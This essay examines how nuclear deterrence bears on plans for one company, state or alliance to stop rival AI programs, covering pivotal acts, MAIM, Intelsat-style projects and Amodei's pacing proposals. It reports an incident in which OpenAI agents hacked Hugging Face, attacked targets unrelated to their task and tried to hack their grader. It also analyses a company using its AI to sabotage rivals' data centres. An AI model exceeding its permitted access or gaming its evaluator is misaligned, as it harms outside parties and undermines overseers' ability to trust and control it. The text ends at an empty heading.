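# Nuclear deterrence and the case for state-led or multilateral restraint of AI

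## Why plans to stop rival AI programs meet nuclear weapons

Some people who work on AI risk have proposed that whoever first builds a sufficiently capable AI should use it to stop every other dangerous AI project. Several of the likely targets are in countries with nuclear weapons, so trying to stop them could lead to nuclear war. The debate draws on both AI strategy and the older theory of nuclear deterrence.

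Suppose a company holds the most capable AI in the world. Seven other groups are a year or two behind it. Six are private firms, and the seventh belongs to the government of a nuclear-armed state, which keeps it in guarded data centres on its own soil. The company's leaders believe that any of the seven could, by mistake, build a system that nobody can control. Their own AI finds software flaws faster than defenders can patch them, and their engineers think they could use it to wreck the chips in all seven groups' data centres over a weekend. If the leaders went ahead with this plan, which they are considering, the government would see a foreign attack destroying a national program and might retaliate with nuclear missiles.

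### What the company would have to achieve

Strategists call the company's plan a pivotal act, meaning a single action, made possible by very capable AI, that prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI for a long time. The best-known argument for one is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work) to kill everyone. Yudkowsky argues that because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, five other actors will be able to destroy the world about two years after the leading actor can. If the leader merely holds back, one of the five will go ahead. He concludes that somebody must use such a system to change the situation permanently while only one or a few actors have one.

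Yudkowsky's usual example of an act that would stop rival AI programs is "burn all GPUs", the processors that train and run AI models. He doesn't advocate this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of how much power the real act would take, and as a test for gentler ideas, most of which fail. An AI that posts well-informed arguments on social media might improve public debate, but it would not stop a competing lab from building something lethal six months later. By the same reasoning, the company in the example can't stop only the six private projects and leave the government's running.

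How much the company can do depends on its capability margin, meaning how far its AI, and what it can do with that AI, exceeds what rivals can do or defend against. This margin varies by task, so the company might be able to break into data centres but unable to find a submarine. A decisive strategic advantage is a much larger lead, enough to let one actor impose its will on all others, including nuclear-armed states. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by the blogger pimpale, describes it in military terms, as the ability to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. An attack on an opponent's nuclear forces or the means of commanding them is called counterforce.

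Writers who expect a lead this large usually have superintelligence in mind, in the sense of AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" as its word for AI in general, which is a much broader category.)

### Deterrence, and two kinds of first move

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib credit it with a central part in keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), they explain that a nuclear arsenal deters even an enemy with overwhelming superiority in conventional weapons, because that enemy could win every conventional battle and still lose its cities.

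The threat of nuclear retaliation works only if the weapons survive a first strike. The ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack is called second-strike capability. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani called a secure second-strike capability the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence, because striking first is suicidal while both sides have one. This is why states put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. Survival matters more than the size of the stockpile. Russia has roughly 1,796 deployed warheads, and an attack that somehow destroyed 99 per cent of them would leave about 18.

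Nuclear threats also protect only what a state would plausibly risk its own destruction to defend. Goldstein and Salib point out that the US arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. The stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable, because carrying it out would have invited a Russian counterstrike. Governments have not settled whether an AI program is worth that risk.

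Strategists also distinguish preventive attacks, which aim to stop a threat that may grow later, from preemptive attacks, which respond to a threat believed to be imminent. In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran, and the United States joined by striking Iranian nuclear facilities, with the stated goal of non-proliferation. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), judged that the 12-day war served to normalise the preventive use of force. Unlike the government in the example, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

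The company's plan would be preventive, since none of the seven groups has yet built the system the company fears. The government could also strike first. Its attack would be preemptive if it learned of the plan a few days ahead and bombed the company's data centres, and preventive if it bombed them a year earlier because it saw the company's lead growing.

### The argument in five premises

The difficulty facing the company can be set out as a short argument, in which the last two steps follow from the others.

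1. Stopping all rivals means disabling programs that a nuclear-armed state protects. The two countries at the centre of talk of an AI race, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and some official advisers want governments to take charge. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2024 recommendation by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A private data centre can fall under the same protection, because states defend their territory as well as their own buildings.

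2. That state may treat the act as an attack on its vital interests. It would lose expensive machines, but it would also face a rival with a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. The essay in TIME, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, makes the point symmetrically: the United States might threaten cyberattacks to keep Beijing from getting there first, and neither Xi Jinping nor Vladimir Putin would stand by if an American monopoly were close. The premise needs only "may". How likely a state is to fight over an AI program is a matter of dispute.

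3. The state keeps forces that can retaliate. Wrecking the chips in a data centre leaves the warheads where they were, on submarines and in silos, with crews whose job is to fire them after something much worse has happened.

4. So the act risks nuclear war, unless the actor can prevent retaliation or has the state's consent. To prevent retaliation by force, the company would have to disable the missiles or cut the links to the people who launch them. It would then be carrying out a counterforce attack on top of its attack on the chips, and analysts disagree about whether any AI could make one succeed. With consent, there is no attack to answer: the state has agreed to the shutdown, perhaps because it shares the fear behind it.

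5. Planners must therefore seek either a much larger margin or consent. The margin they need is the one that defeats a nuclear arsenal, which is a good deal more than the one that defeats a data centre's security team.

A little notation shows where each remedy works. For one protecting state, let *a* be the chance that it treats the act as an attack on its vital interests, *s* the chance that enough of its forces then survive to retaliate, and *u* the chance that its leaders then use them. The risk of nuclear retaliation from that state is

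r = a × s × u.

A larger margin lowers *s* and consent lowers *a*, but *u* depends on the other government. If the act affects programs protected by *n* states, each with the same independent risk *r* of retaliating, the chance that at least one retaliates is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With five states and an invented risk of 5 per cent each, the chance is about 23 per cent. Independence is a generous simplification, since nuclear-armed states watch one another closely and a launch by one would alarm the rest.

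The word "must" in the fifth premise also assumes that planners won't accept the risk, but some might. Yudkowsky, who regards everyone's death as the default outcome, writes that he would accept a powerful AI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He is referring to the AI's own failures, not a nuclear exchange, but anyone who reasons this way could decide to go ahead at 23 per cent.

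Others would rather not rely on a single act. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposes that humanity change course through many acts by many people and institutions. He concedes that this requires more coordination, but thinks it may still be more feasible because nobody has to take such an extreme risk.

### The arsenals

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The figures below are for January 2026 and come from *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The military stockpile also includes stored warheads that a state could deploy after some preparation, and the total inventory includes the stockpile plus retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

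| Country | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| **World** | **4,012** | **9,745** | **12,187** |

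Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads are on ballistic missiles at high alert. Nearly all of these are Russian or American, with smaller numbers in France and Britain. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired weapons; the usable stockpile grew by roughly 130 during 2025.

China's row is the most likely to mislead. Only about 34 of its 620 warheads appear to be deployed, and Kristensen and Korda consider even that number quite uncertain. But the US Defense Department believes that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silo fields and now keeps missile submarines on near-continuous patrol. China is also building an early-warning system that could let it launch before incoming missiles land. Kristensen and Korda interpret the new deployments and this system as an effort to strengthen China's second strike. SIPRI's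 *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) adds that China could have at least as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States by the turn of the decade, though far fewer warheads.

All of these numbers are estimates, and some are rough. North Korea may have enough fissile material for at least 90 warheads but has probably assembled about 60. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) note in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that most nuclear-armed states publish essentially nothing about the size of their stockpiles. That secrecy makes it harder to plan how to prevent retaliation, which would require knowing how many weapons exist and where they are.

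Russia and the United States used to share much more information about their nuclear forces. Their last treaty on long-range nuclear forces, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads under its counting rules and provided for data exchanges and on-site inspections. The treaty had weakened before it expired. According to PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*, inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, though the Kremlin said it was not leaving the pact altogether.

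New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Putin had offered to keep to its central limits for another year, but the United States had not formally replied when the treaty lapsed (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Six days later, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would observe the limits as long as the United States did. The United States pressed for a new treaty that would also cover China's nuclear build-up. China's disarmament ambassador answered that China would not join disarmament talks "at this stage" and that the United States and Russia should cut their arsenals first.

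The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps toward limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The association's editorial, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), notes that the United States is still not negotiating arms control with either China or Russia.

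For the first time in decades, no treaty caps US and Russian long-range forces. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that losing shared information and a regular channel for talks encourages each side to plan for the worst. If its data centres all failed at once, a government planning for the worst might not assume that the attacker was interested only in AI.

### Four routes

People who accept some version of the five premises have proposed four strategies. A single company could act alone, counting on a lead so large that no state could counter it. A leading state or alliance could build up the lead and use it to set the terms on which everyone else develops AI. Rival states could deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt, an arrangement its proponents call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Or governments could agree to limit the most capable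 AI and rely on verification, meaning methods for checking one another's compliance.

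## The case for one company acting alone

The case for letting one company stop everybody else rests on the belief that every gentler plan fails. *AGI Ruin* starts with the difficulty of alignment, which means getting an AI to reliably do what its makers intend. Yudkowsky believes researchers would solve it if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he expects them to get neither. The first attempt at a dangerous level of capability has to work, because a powerful system with the wrong goals would kill the people who might have learned from the mistake. Researchers also have limited time, because other developers are catching up.

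Holding back only delays the danger, because weaker groups would later be able to build the same systems. Yudkowsky thinks that only a complete worldwide halt to both hardware and software progress would remove it. In 2022 he saw little sign of such a halt, since the leaders of some large labs openly disdained talk of AI safety (his recurring example is Facebook AI Research). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disputes much of Yudkowsky's list, partly agrees. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he expects no strong consensus about the danger until AI systems already pose a serious risk every year, and he thinks there is a good chance that the world would respond unproductively even if a consensus formed.

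If persuasion and regulation are too slow, that leaves the first careful developer to stop the rest.

### Why weaker acts are said to fail

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, defines a pivotal act as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Curing cancer doesn't qualify, and neither does proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. The entry keeps the definition strict to guard against researchers stretching it to cover whatever they already know how to do. It compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, the red ones good and the black ones fatal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent is welcome but not pivotal, while a card that turns the remaining aces from 10 per cent red to 90 per cent red is pivotal.

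Some of the candidate actions Arbital lists don't involve attacking anyone or damaging foreign data centres. In one, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times human speed. Each copy could do about 190 years of alignment work in a week. Rivals would still be building AI, though, so someone would have to use what the copies learned to stop them, or persuade them to adopt it.

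Yudkowsky uses destroying all advanced AI chips as a placeholder example of a pivotal act, meaning one that would stop others from building dangerous AI. He imagines nanomachines, robots on the scale of molecules, searching the open world for every processor. He wouldn't choose this in practice because a system that could do it would be needlessly hard to align. He wanted an example he could disown because every pivotal act he knows of falls outside what people consider respectable.

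He argues that a weaker system would not be enough. If people could already stop every rival lab, they wouldn't need to wait for a powerful AI, but they can't, because the rivals resist and are about as capable as they are. They therefore need an AI that can do things they couldn't work out for themselves, and they can't make such an AI safe by keeping it weak. A system that handles only harmless tasks is safe, but it leaves the other labs running.

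Much of this depends on the word "resist". If a government agreed to close a data centre, inspectors could shut it down without superhuman AI. The claim that weak acts fail is therefore partly a claim that governments can't be persuaded to agree, and *AGI Ruin* devotes far less argument to that than to the technical problems.

### The lead the company would need

The company with seven rivals has to stop every other program at once, including the government's, because a group that sees another group's chips fail will unplug its own. As Yudkowsky points out, nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs, because people will notice.

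Disabling every site is much harder than disabling most of them. Suppose the seven groups have ten sites each, and the company's malware has a 99 per cent chance of disabling any one site. If those chances are independent, the company has about a 49 per cent chance of disabling all seventy. To raise that to 95 per cent, it would need a success rate of roughly 99.93 per cent per site, on first use, against defences it can't practise on.

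The effect also has to last, and chip factories would go on making replacements unless the company destroyed the factories too, or kept watch and struck again. Each new strike would again risk a nuclear response. In the earlier example with five protecting states, a second attack would raise the overall chance of one from about 23 per cent to about 40 per cent.

The company might try to avoid provoking anyone by making the damage look like an accident, but if seven rival programs failed in one weekend and only its own kept running, investigators would suspect it first. Destroying its own chips as well would make it look less guilty, but would also end its lead. Slow, quiet sabotage would raise less alarm, but would give each victim months to find it.

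Otherwise the company has to prevent retaliation by force. Supporters of the plan can answer that an AI capable of the first job could do this too. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, made a related claim on Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). He said that if an AI were as far above people as people are above ants, whoever controlled it would probably have a decisive advantage over every other actor. He offered this as a reason to worry about concentrated power, not as a plan.

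If he is right, the company must trust its AI to disable nuclear arsenals as well as destroy chips, and by Yudkowsky's reasoning, more powerful tasks are more dangerous to hand over. His passage on burning GPUs doesn't discuss retaliation. Accounting for retaliation makes an alignment problem he already considers close to hopeless even harder.

One company may also never gain such a lead. The plan is most plausible if a sudden jump puts one developer's AI far ahead of everyone else's. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a much-debated post on the forum LessWrong, argues that no such jump has come, even though developers already use AI heavily in AI research. Systems have improved gradually. If that continues, the company's rivals will have defenders nearly as good as its attackers.

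One commenter replied that danger could stay near zero through many even steps of progress and then climb steeply. That may be so, and it would justify the fear of sudden danger, but it doesn't support the plan for one company to act alone, because a system can become dangerous without its owner being far ahead of anyone. The plan gets better support from another participant, who reported that Christiano, long the best-known believer in gradual progress, now gives only a 40 per cent chance to a slow takeoff. He defines this as output doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

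### Whose act it would be

A state that attacked rival AI programs would at least have its own missiles to deter retaliation, but the company has none. It depends on a host government for electricity, licences and physical protection. If that government learned of the plan, it could send police to the server rooms, and it would have good reason to, since the retaliation would probably hit its cities.

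International law has rules on when a private act counts as a state's. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, set them out in 2001 in its Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as existing law. By default, what companies and private people do is not the conduct of their state.

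In some cases, a company's act does count as the state's. Under Article 5, it counts if the law has empowered the company to exercise governmental authority and the company was acting in that capacity, as a private firm might when it runs a prison. Under Article 8, it counts if the company was in fact following the state's instructions or acting under its direction or control.

The legal test for "control" is hard to meet. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but declined to attribute their abuses to it without proof that it had effective control of the operations concerned. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later applied a looser test to organised armed groups. In 2007 the Court refused to adopt that test for deciding state responsibility. By the Court's standard, a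 government would have enough control to be responsible for the attack if it chose the targets, but not if it merely subsidised the company's data centres.

Article 11 may be the most likely way for the company's conduct to be attributed to its host state. It covers conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own afterwards. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it, and the Court held that this made it an act of the Iranian state. The company's host state would have jurisdiction over the firm with the only advanced AI left in the world. Praising what the company did might not amount to adoption, but taking over the system and using it to keep everyone else shut down very likely would.

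The host state can also be at fault. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the Court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. If an official heard about the plan and did nothing, the state could be responsible for that failure, even if the sabotage itself remained a private act.

A rival government would have to apply these rules within hours and without the evidence, most of which would sit in the host's classified files. Something on a much smaller scale has already happened by accident. In July 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner. An unintended break-in that no government ordered isn't a state's act under Article 8. If the models had got into a Chinese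 military laboratory instead, though, Beijing would have had only Washington's and OpenAI's word for that. (Whether a victim may answer with force is a separate body of law.)

### Critch's objections, and the replies

Andrew Critch thinks the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he accepts its premises that AI could cause human extinction and that one of the other projects will probably build an unsafe system if the world lets them keep running. But he denies that the first developer should therefore attack the rest.

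Critch argues that such a company would have to hire people who can tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions would stop cooperating with it, and its staff would stop trusting each other as their numbers grew and people came and went. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut them down. In his follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he adds that a chief executive would have to wonder whether employees this willing to break into other companies might one day leave with a thumb drive and use an AI against their own company.

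The company's intention would leak. Competitors who heard of it would race harder and take more risks, because they would fear for their property and perhaps their lives. Critch is writing about companies, but intelligence agencies hear rumours too. A nuclear-armed state that believed the plan was real would have a motive for a preventive attack years before the company could carry it out.

Critch would rather have developers show surprising capabilities to influential outsiders who had doubted them, so that those outsiders help bring in regulation. He thinks humanity should have tools for destroying AI hardware in an emergency, including when an irresponsible nation is building AI unsafely, but he objects to AI companies planning the use of such force.

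In the comments, one reader replied that people who talk about pivotal acts are picturing a world in which most organisations don't share their fear. Telling them that this is a job for the United Nations doesn't help if they can't make the United Nations care. "Humanity should do X," the reader wrote, "is not a plan." On this view, these people are more pessimistic than Critch about whether evidence will persuade governments, but they haven't committed the fallacy he accuses them of.

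In his reply, Yudkowsky criticized Critch's example of a better process, an "AI immune system" of electromagnetic pulse emitters across many jurisdictions that would shut down any equipment running rogue AI. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use on countries that refused. He said he had written "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such measures are, and that a vague proposal only sounds gentler. Another commenter asked whether the system would fire into China or Russia if it detected a rogue AI there, which "could be awkward if they're not already on board".

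The objection is fair, but Critch had a partial answer. He imagined several states and companies each installing their own part of the immune system, and states that police their own territory don't provoke one another. The immune system works where governments want it, but elsewhere it faces the same nuclear threat as the company's plan. The dispute is therefore about whether governments will come to want it, and events in the following year supported Critch on this more than his critics expected.

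### Why MIRI turned to governments

MIRI had put most of its hope in technical solutions. According to Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute began a research push in 2017 that its then leader, Nate Soares, said had "largely failed" by the end of 2020. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In 2023 it made policy its top priority, specifically seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

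Bourgon gives two reasons for the change. MIRI had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and ChatGPT had led the public and policymakers to take the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's essay on the subject was TIME's most-read page for a week, and at a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom. Critch had described a similar process, in which a startling capability persuades people who had been indifferent.

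Before that, MIRI had thought the obstacles to an international agreement were so obvious that it had "much more hope" in using aligned AI to stop the spread of dangerous systems. The shift was in relative odds, and Bourgon still called policy efforts very unlikely to save anyone. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) briefly gives the same two reasons. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments made an international effort to suspend frontier AI research. It has since drafted a treaty.

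Fear of nuclear war is not among the stated reasons. Bourgon's update mentions nuclear war only when quoting a statement by AI scientists and executives that ranks AI extinction risk alongside it. Yudkowsky's essay for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), even calls for allied nuclear states to be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" if that reduces the risk from large training runs.

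Some readers took this as a call to use nuclear weapons. In a clarification reposted on LessWrong as *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism of “calling for violence”*, Yudkowsky wrote that he meant conventional strikes on a data centre, even if its nuclear-armed owner threatened to retaliate. He still supports the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He also wanted the allies to announce well in advance what they would attack, because he blames both world wars on a lack of such clarity. He conceded that striking a country that never signed the treaty would be extraordinary, and he didn't expect governments to adopt the policy.

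The treaty Yudkowsky wanted also carries a nuclear risk, as he knew, but under it an alliance would use the force rather than a single company. He insists on a difference between lawful and unlawful force, though he allows that lawful force can be wrong and unlawful force occasionally right. An alliance that declares a threshold and then enforces it has at least some claim to be acting lawfully, while a company that wrecks seven data centre networks over a weekend has almost none.

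### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

A recent case gives some idea of how leading companies behave when their AI finds something strategically dangerous. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and have restricted access to the findings.

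The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The newer post-quantum standards, built to withstand quantum computers, don't have these weaknesses, and both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027. Still, a company planning sabotage would want to keep a flaw in widely used cryptography secret, since the flaw might give it access to a rival's network.

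The government was pleased to be involved. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the White House circulated the companies' statement together with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who called cooperation between the companies and the federal government essential to national security. Clayton also reminded the companies of their commitment in the White House Accord to act responsibly.

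This was an easier test than the one facing the company with seven rivals. Disclosure served the companies' own interests, because they rely on the same cryptography as everyone else and a defence already existed. Neither had to choose between obeying its government and, as it saw things, saving the world. But the episode counts against the idea of a lone developer with a secret that nobody can match. The two companies reached similar findings within months of each other, and they warned in their statement that American labs are not the only ones doing research.

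It also makes a future denial harder to believe. The companies reported only to their own government, and Caputo and colleagues describe its spy chief praising the arrangement. If either company's AI later broke into a Chinese program through a flaw of this sort, Washington could truthfully say it had given no instructions, but Chinese officials would remember December 2026 and might well not believe it.

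### Margin and legitimacy

A commenter on Critch's essay suggested treating technical and political ability as substitutes. Someone who could build a godlike AI alone would need no one's agreement, and a ruler whom everyone obeyed would need no AI. Any realistic plan needs both abilities, and needs more of one if it has less of the other.

A company acting alone has almost no legitimacy, meaning the rightful authority to make a decision that binds others. Its directors answer to shareholders and to the law of one country, and neither can authorise them to destroy property in another. Its capability margin must therefore make up for all the legitimacy it lacks. The company must disable every rival AI program at the first attempt and keep them all from rebuilding. It must also disarm, or completely deceive, each nuclear-armed state that protects one, and hide its preparations from a host government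 that can cut off its electricity. To do all this, a company with no army or territory would need a decisive strategic advantage.

The company can lower this requirement by asking its government for permission. Permission would give it some authority at home and the backing of a nuclear arsenal to deter retaliation, but not the consent of the states it would attack. If the government also directs the operation, the attack counts as an act of the state under Article 8.

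## The case for a state or alliance that leads and sets the terms

A government already has much of what the company lacks. It can close laboratories on its own territory by law, and it has diplomats who can offer rivals a deal. Some governments also have nuclear weapons to discourage retaliation. So people who think someone must hold a commanding lead in AI often want it to be a state or a group of states.

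Advocates of this approach disagree about how many countries should share the lead and what the leaders should do with it. Some want one nation to develop advanced AI before everyone else. Others prefer an alliance of democracies that bargains from strength, or a joint project with many owners.

### A national project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the plainest call for a national AI project in 2024, when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program". It wanted Congress to authorise multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI supplies the Pentagon's highest priority rating. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) treats the recommendation as an example of "AGI Racing", the view that a state should speed up its own AI development to reach AGI before its competitors.

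The commissioners explained how to get AGI quickly but not how having it would stop anyone else, and they offered nothing to the countries left behind.

A government that ran the leading AI project could easily close or absorb every rival laboratory within its borders, and no foreign power would have reason to launch a missile in response. But to stop a nuclear-armed state's program, the government would need nearly the same decisive strategic advantage that a company would.

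A monopoly doesn't produce restraint by itself. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years. In 1946 it proposed international control under the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms and tested its own bomb in 1949.

### An alliance that bargains from strength

*Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, working with close allies. Aschenbrenner wanted them to use their lead to make their systems safe. He thought a lead of a year or two would give them time to do this, but a month or two would not. The essay reportedly influenced people in US policy circles.

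The lead would also let the allies bargain with China. Once China saw that it would lose, the allies would promise not to interfere in its affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept limits on who could build it. Aschenbrenner wanted this deal partly to prevent a last-ditch military attempt to sabotage the Western project.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a similar strategy, which he called "entente", in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, secure its supply of chips and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. The most hostile states would become increasingly isolated, and would eventually do better by taking the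 same bargain than by competing. Amodei later described the 2024 essay, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, as a picture of a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks, which may explain why it says so little about how the bargaining could fail.

The two offers would look different to Beijing. Aschenbrenner's terms would leave the Communist Party in power, though the Party would have to believe that promise. Amodei's would ask it to support a campaign for democracy, which threatens its rule. A government that puts its own survival first might refuse those terms even if it would get cures for cancer in return.

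Both plans also have a timing problem. The offer works best when China is convinced it can't catch up, which is also when it has the strongest motive for a preventive attack. If the allies make the offer early, China may prefer to keep competing, but if they wait, it may no longer trust them to keep their side of the deal once they are dominant. The allies therefore need a lead that is big enough to make competing look hopeless but grows slowly enough that nobody panics before the talks are over.

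It isn't obvious how to measure a lead like that. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the lead should cover, how long it has to last, and how a slightly better model turns into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and the nuclear risk depends on that reaction.

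### A project with many owners

In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggested Intelsat as a model for an international AGI project, which people usually compare to the Manhattan Project or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to build and own a global network of communications satellites. AGI, like satellites, would have mostly commercial uses, so countries might join for the revenue and the service.

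Intelsat was an unequal partnership. Comsat, the American member, started with about 61 per cent of the votes. Its share fell as other countries joined, and the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40 per cent. The United States gave up some control, and in exchange most of its allies put their money into one system rather than several.

A joint AGI project would bring restraint if its members promised to build the most capable AI only together. Intelsat's rules were weaker, since a member had to consult the others before setting up a separate international system but could still go ahead. The project could offer outsiders membership, with votes and a share of the profits. It mainly needs a commercial lead, large enough that joining is worth more to a country than building its own system.

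The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat during the years when its membership mattered most, and it set up a competitor, Intersputnik, in 1971. This caused little concern because a second satellite telephone network could not cause a global catastrophe. If China likewise stayed out of an Intelsat-style AGI project and started its own, the project's members would have restrained one another but would still face a rival program backed by nuclear weapons.

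### How Amodei's position changed

In 2024 Amodei wanted democracies to scale AI quickly, but in September 2026 he wanted them to slow down. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is that AI had been speeding up the development of its successors since about that summer. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

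He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Democratic governments and companies would agree on limits to the pace of AI development. The United States would then seek to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as it could verify their compliance.

Amodei's sequel in November proposed a larger role for the state. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that he wants the government to be able to block companies from releasing a dangerous model or training one internally, through a defined administrative process. He also wants a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. A much stronger new model would have to wait before anyone used it to improve the next one. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according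 to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that, to control the overall pace, Amodei now prefers blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards, rather than capping the computing power that companies use for research.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause. He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He wants to keep chips from China, block its remote access to data centres and protect the secrets of American labs while American companies slow down.

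The case has changed in substance since 2024, because the leader would now accept limits too. But those limits use up the lead. Suppose the democracies are nine months ahead, each day of waiting delays their next model by a day, and their rival doesn't wait at all. A 90-day wait before each model would use up the lead in three generations, while a 14-day wait would use it up in about nineteen.

Anthropic has chosen 14 days for itself. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the 14 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to a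 driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50, and now thought 85 would have been fairer. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, had already attacked the September proposal from the other side, on the grounds that it would help China.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but Parekh notes that they didn't say who would enforce those limits.

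The plan's legal speed limit makes a sudden American advance less likely, so a worried Chinese government has less reason to strike in a hurry. But Beijing can see from the tighter chip controls that the United States intends to stay ahead.

### Whether the race defeats itself

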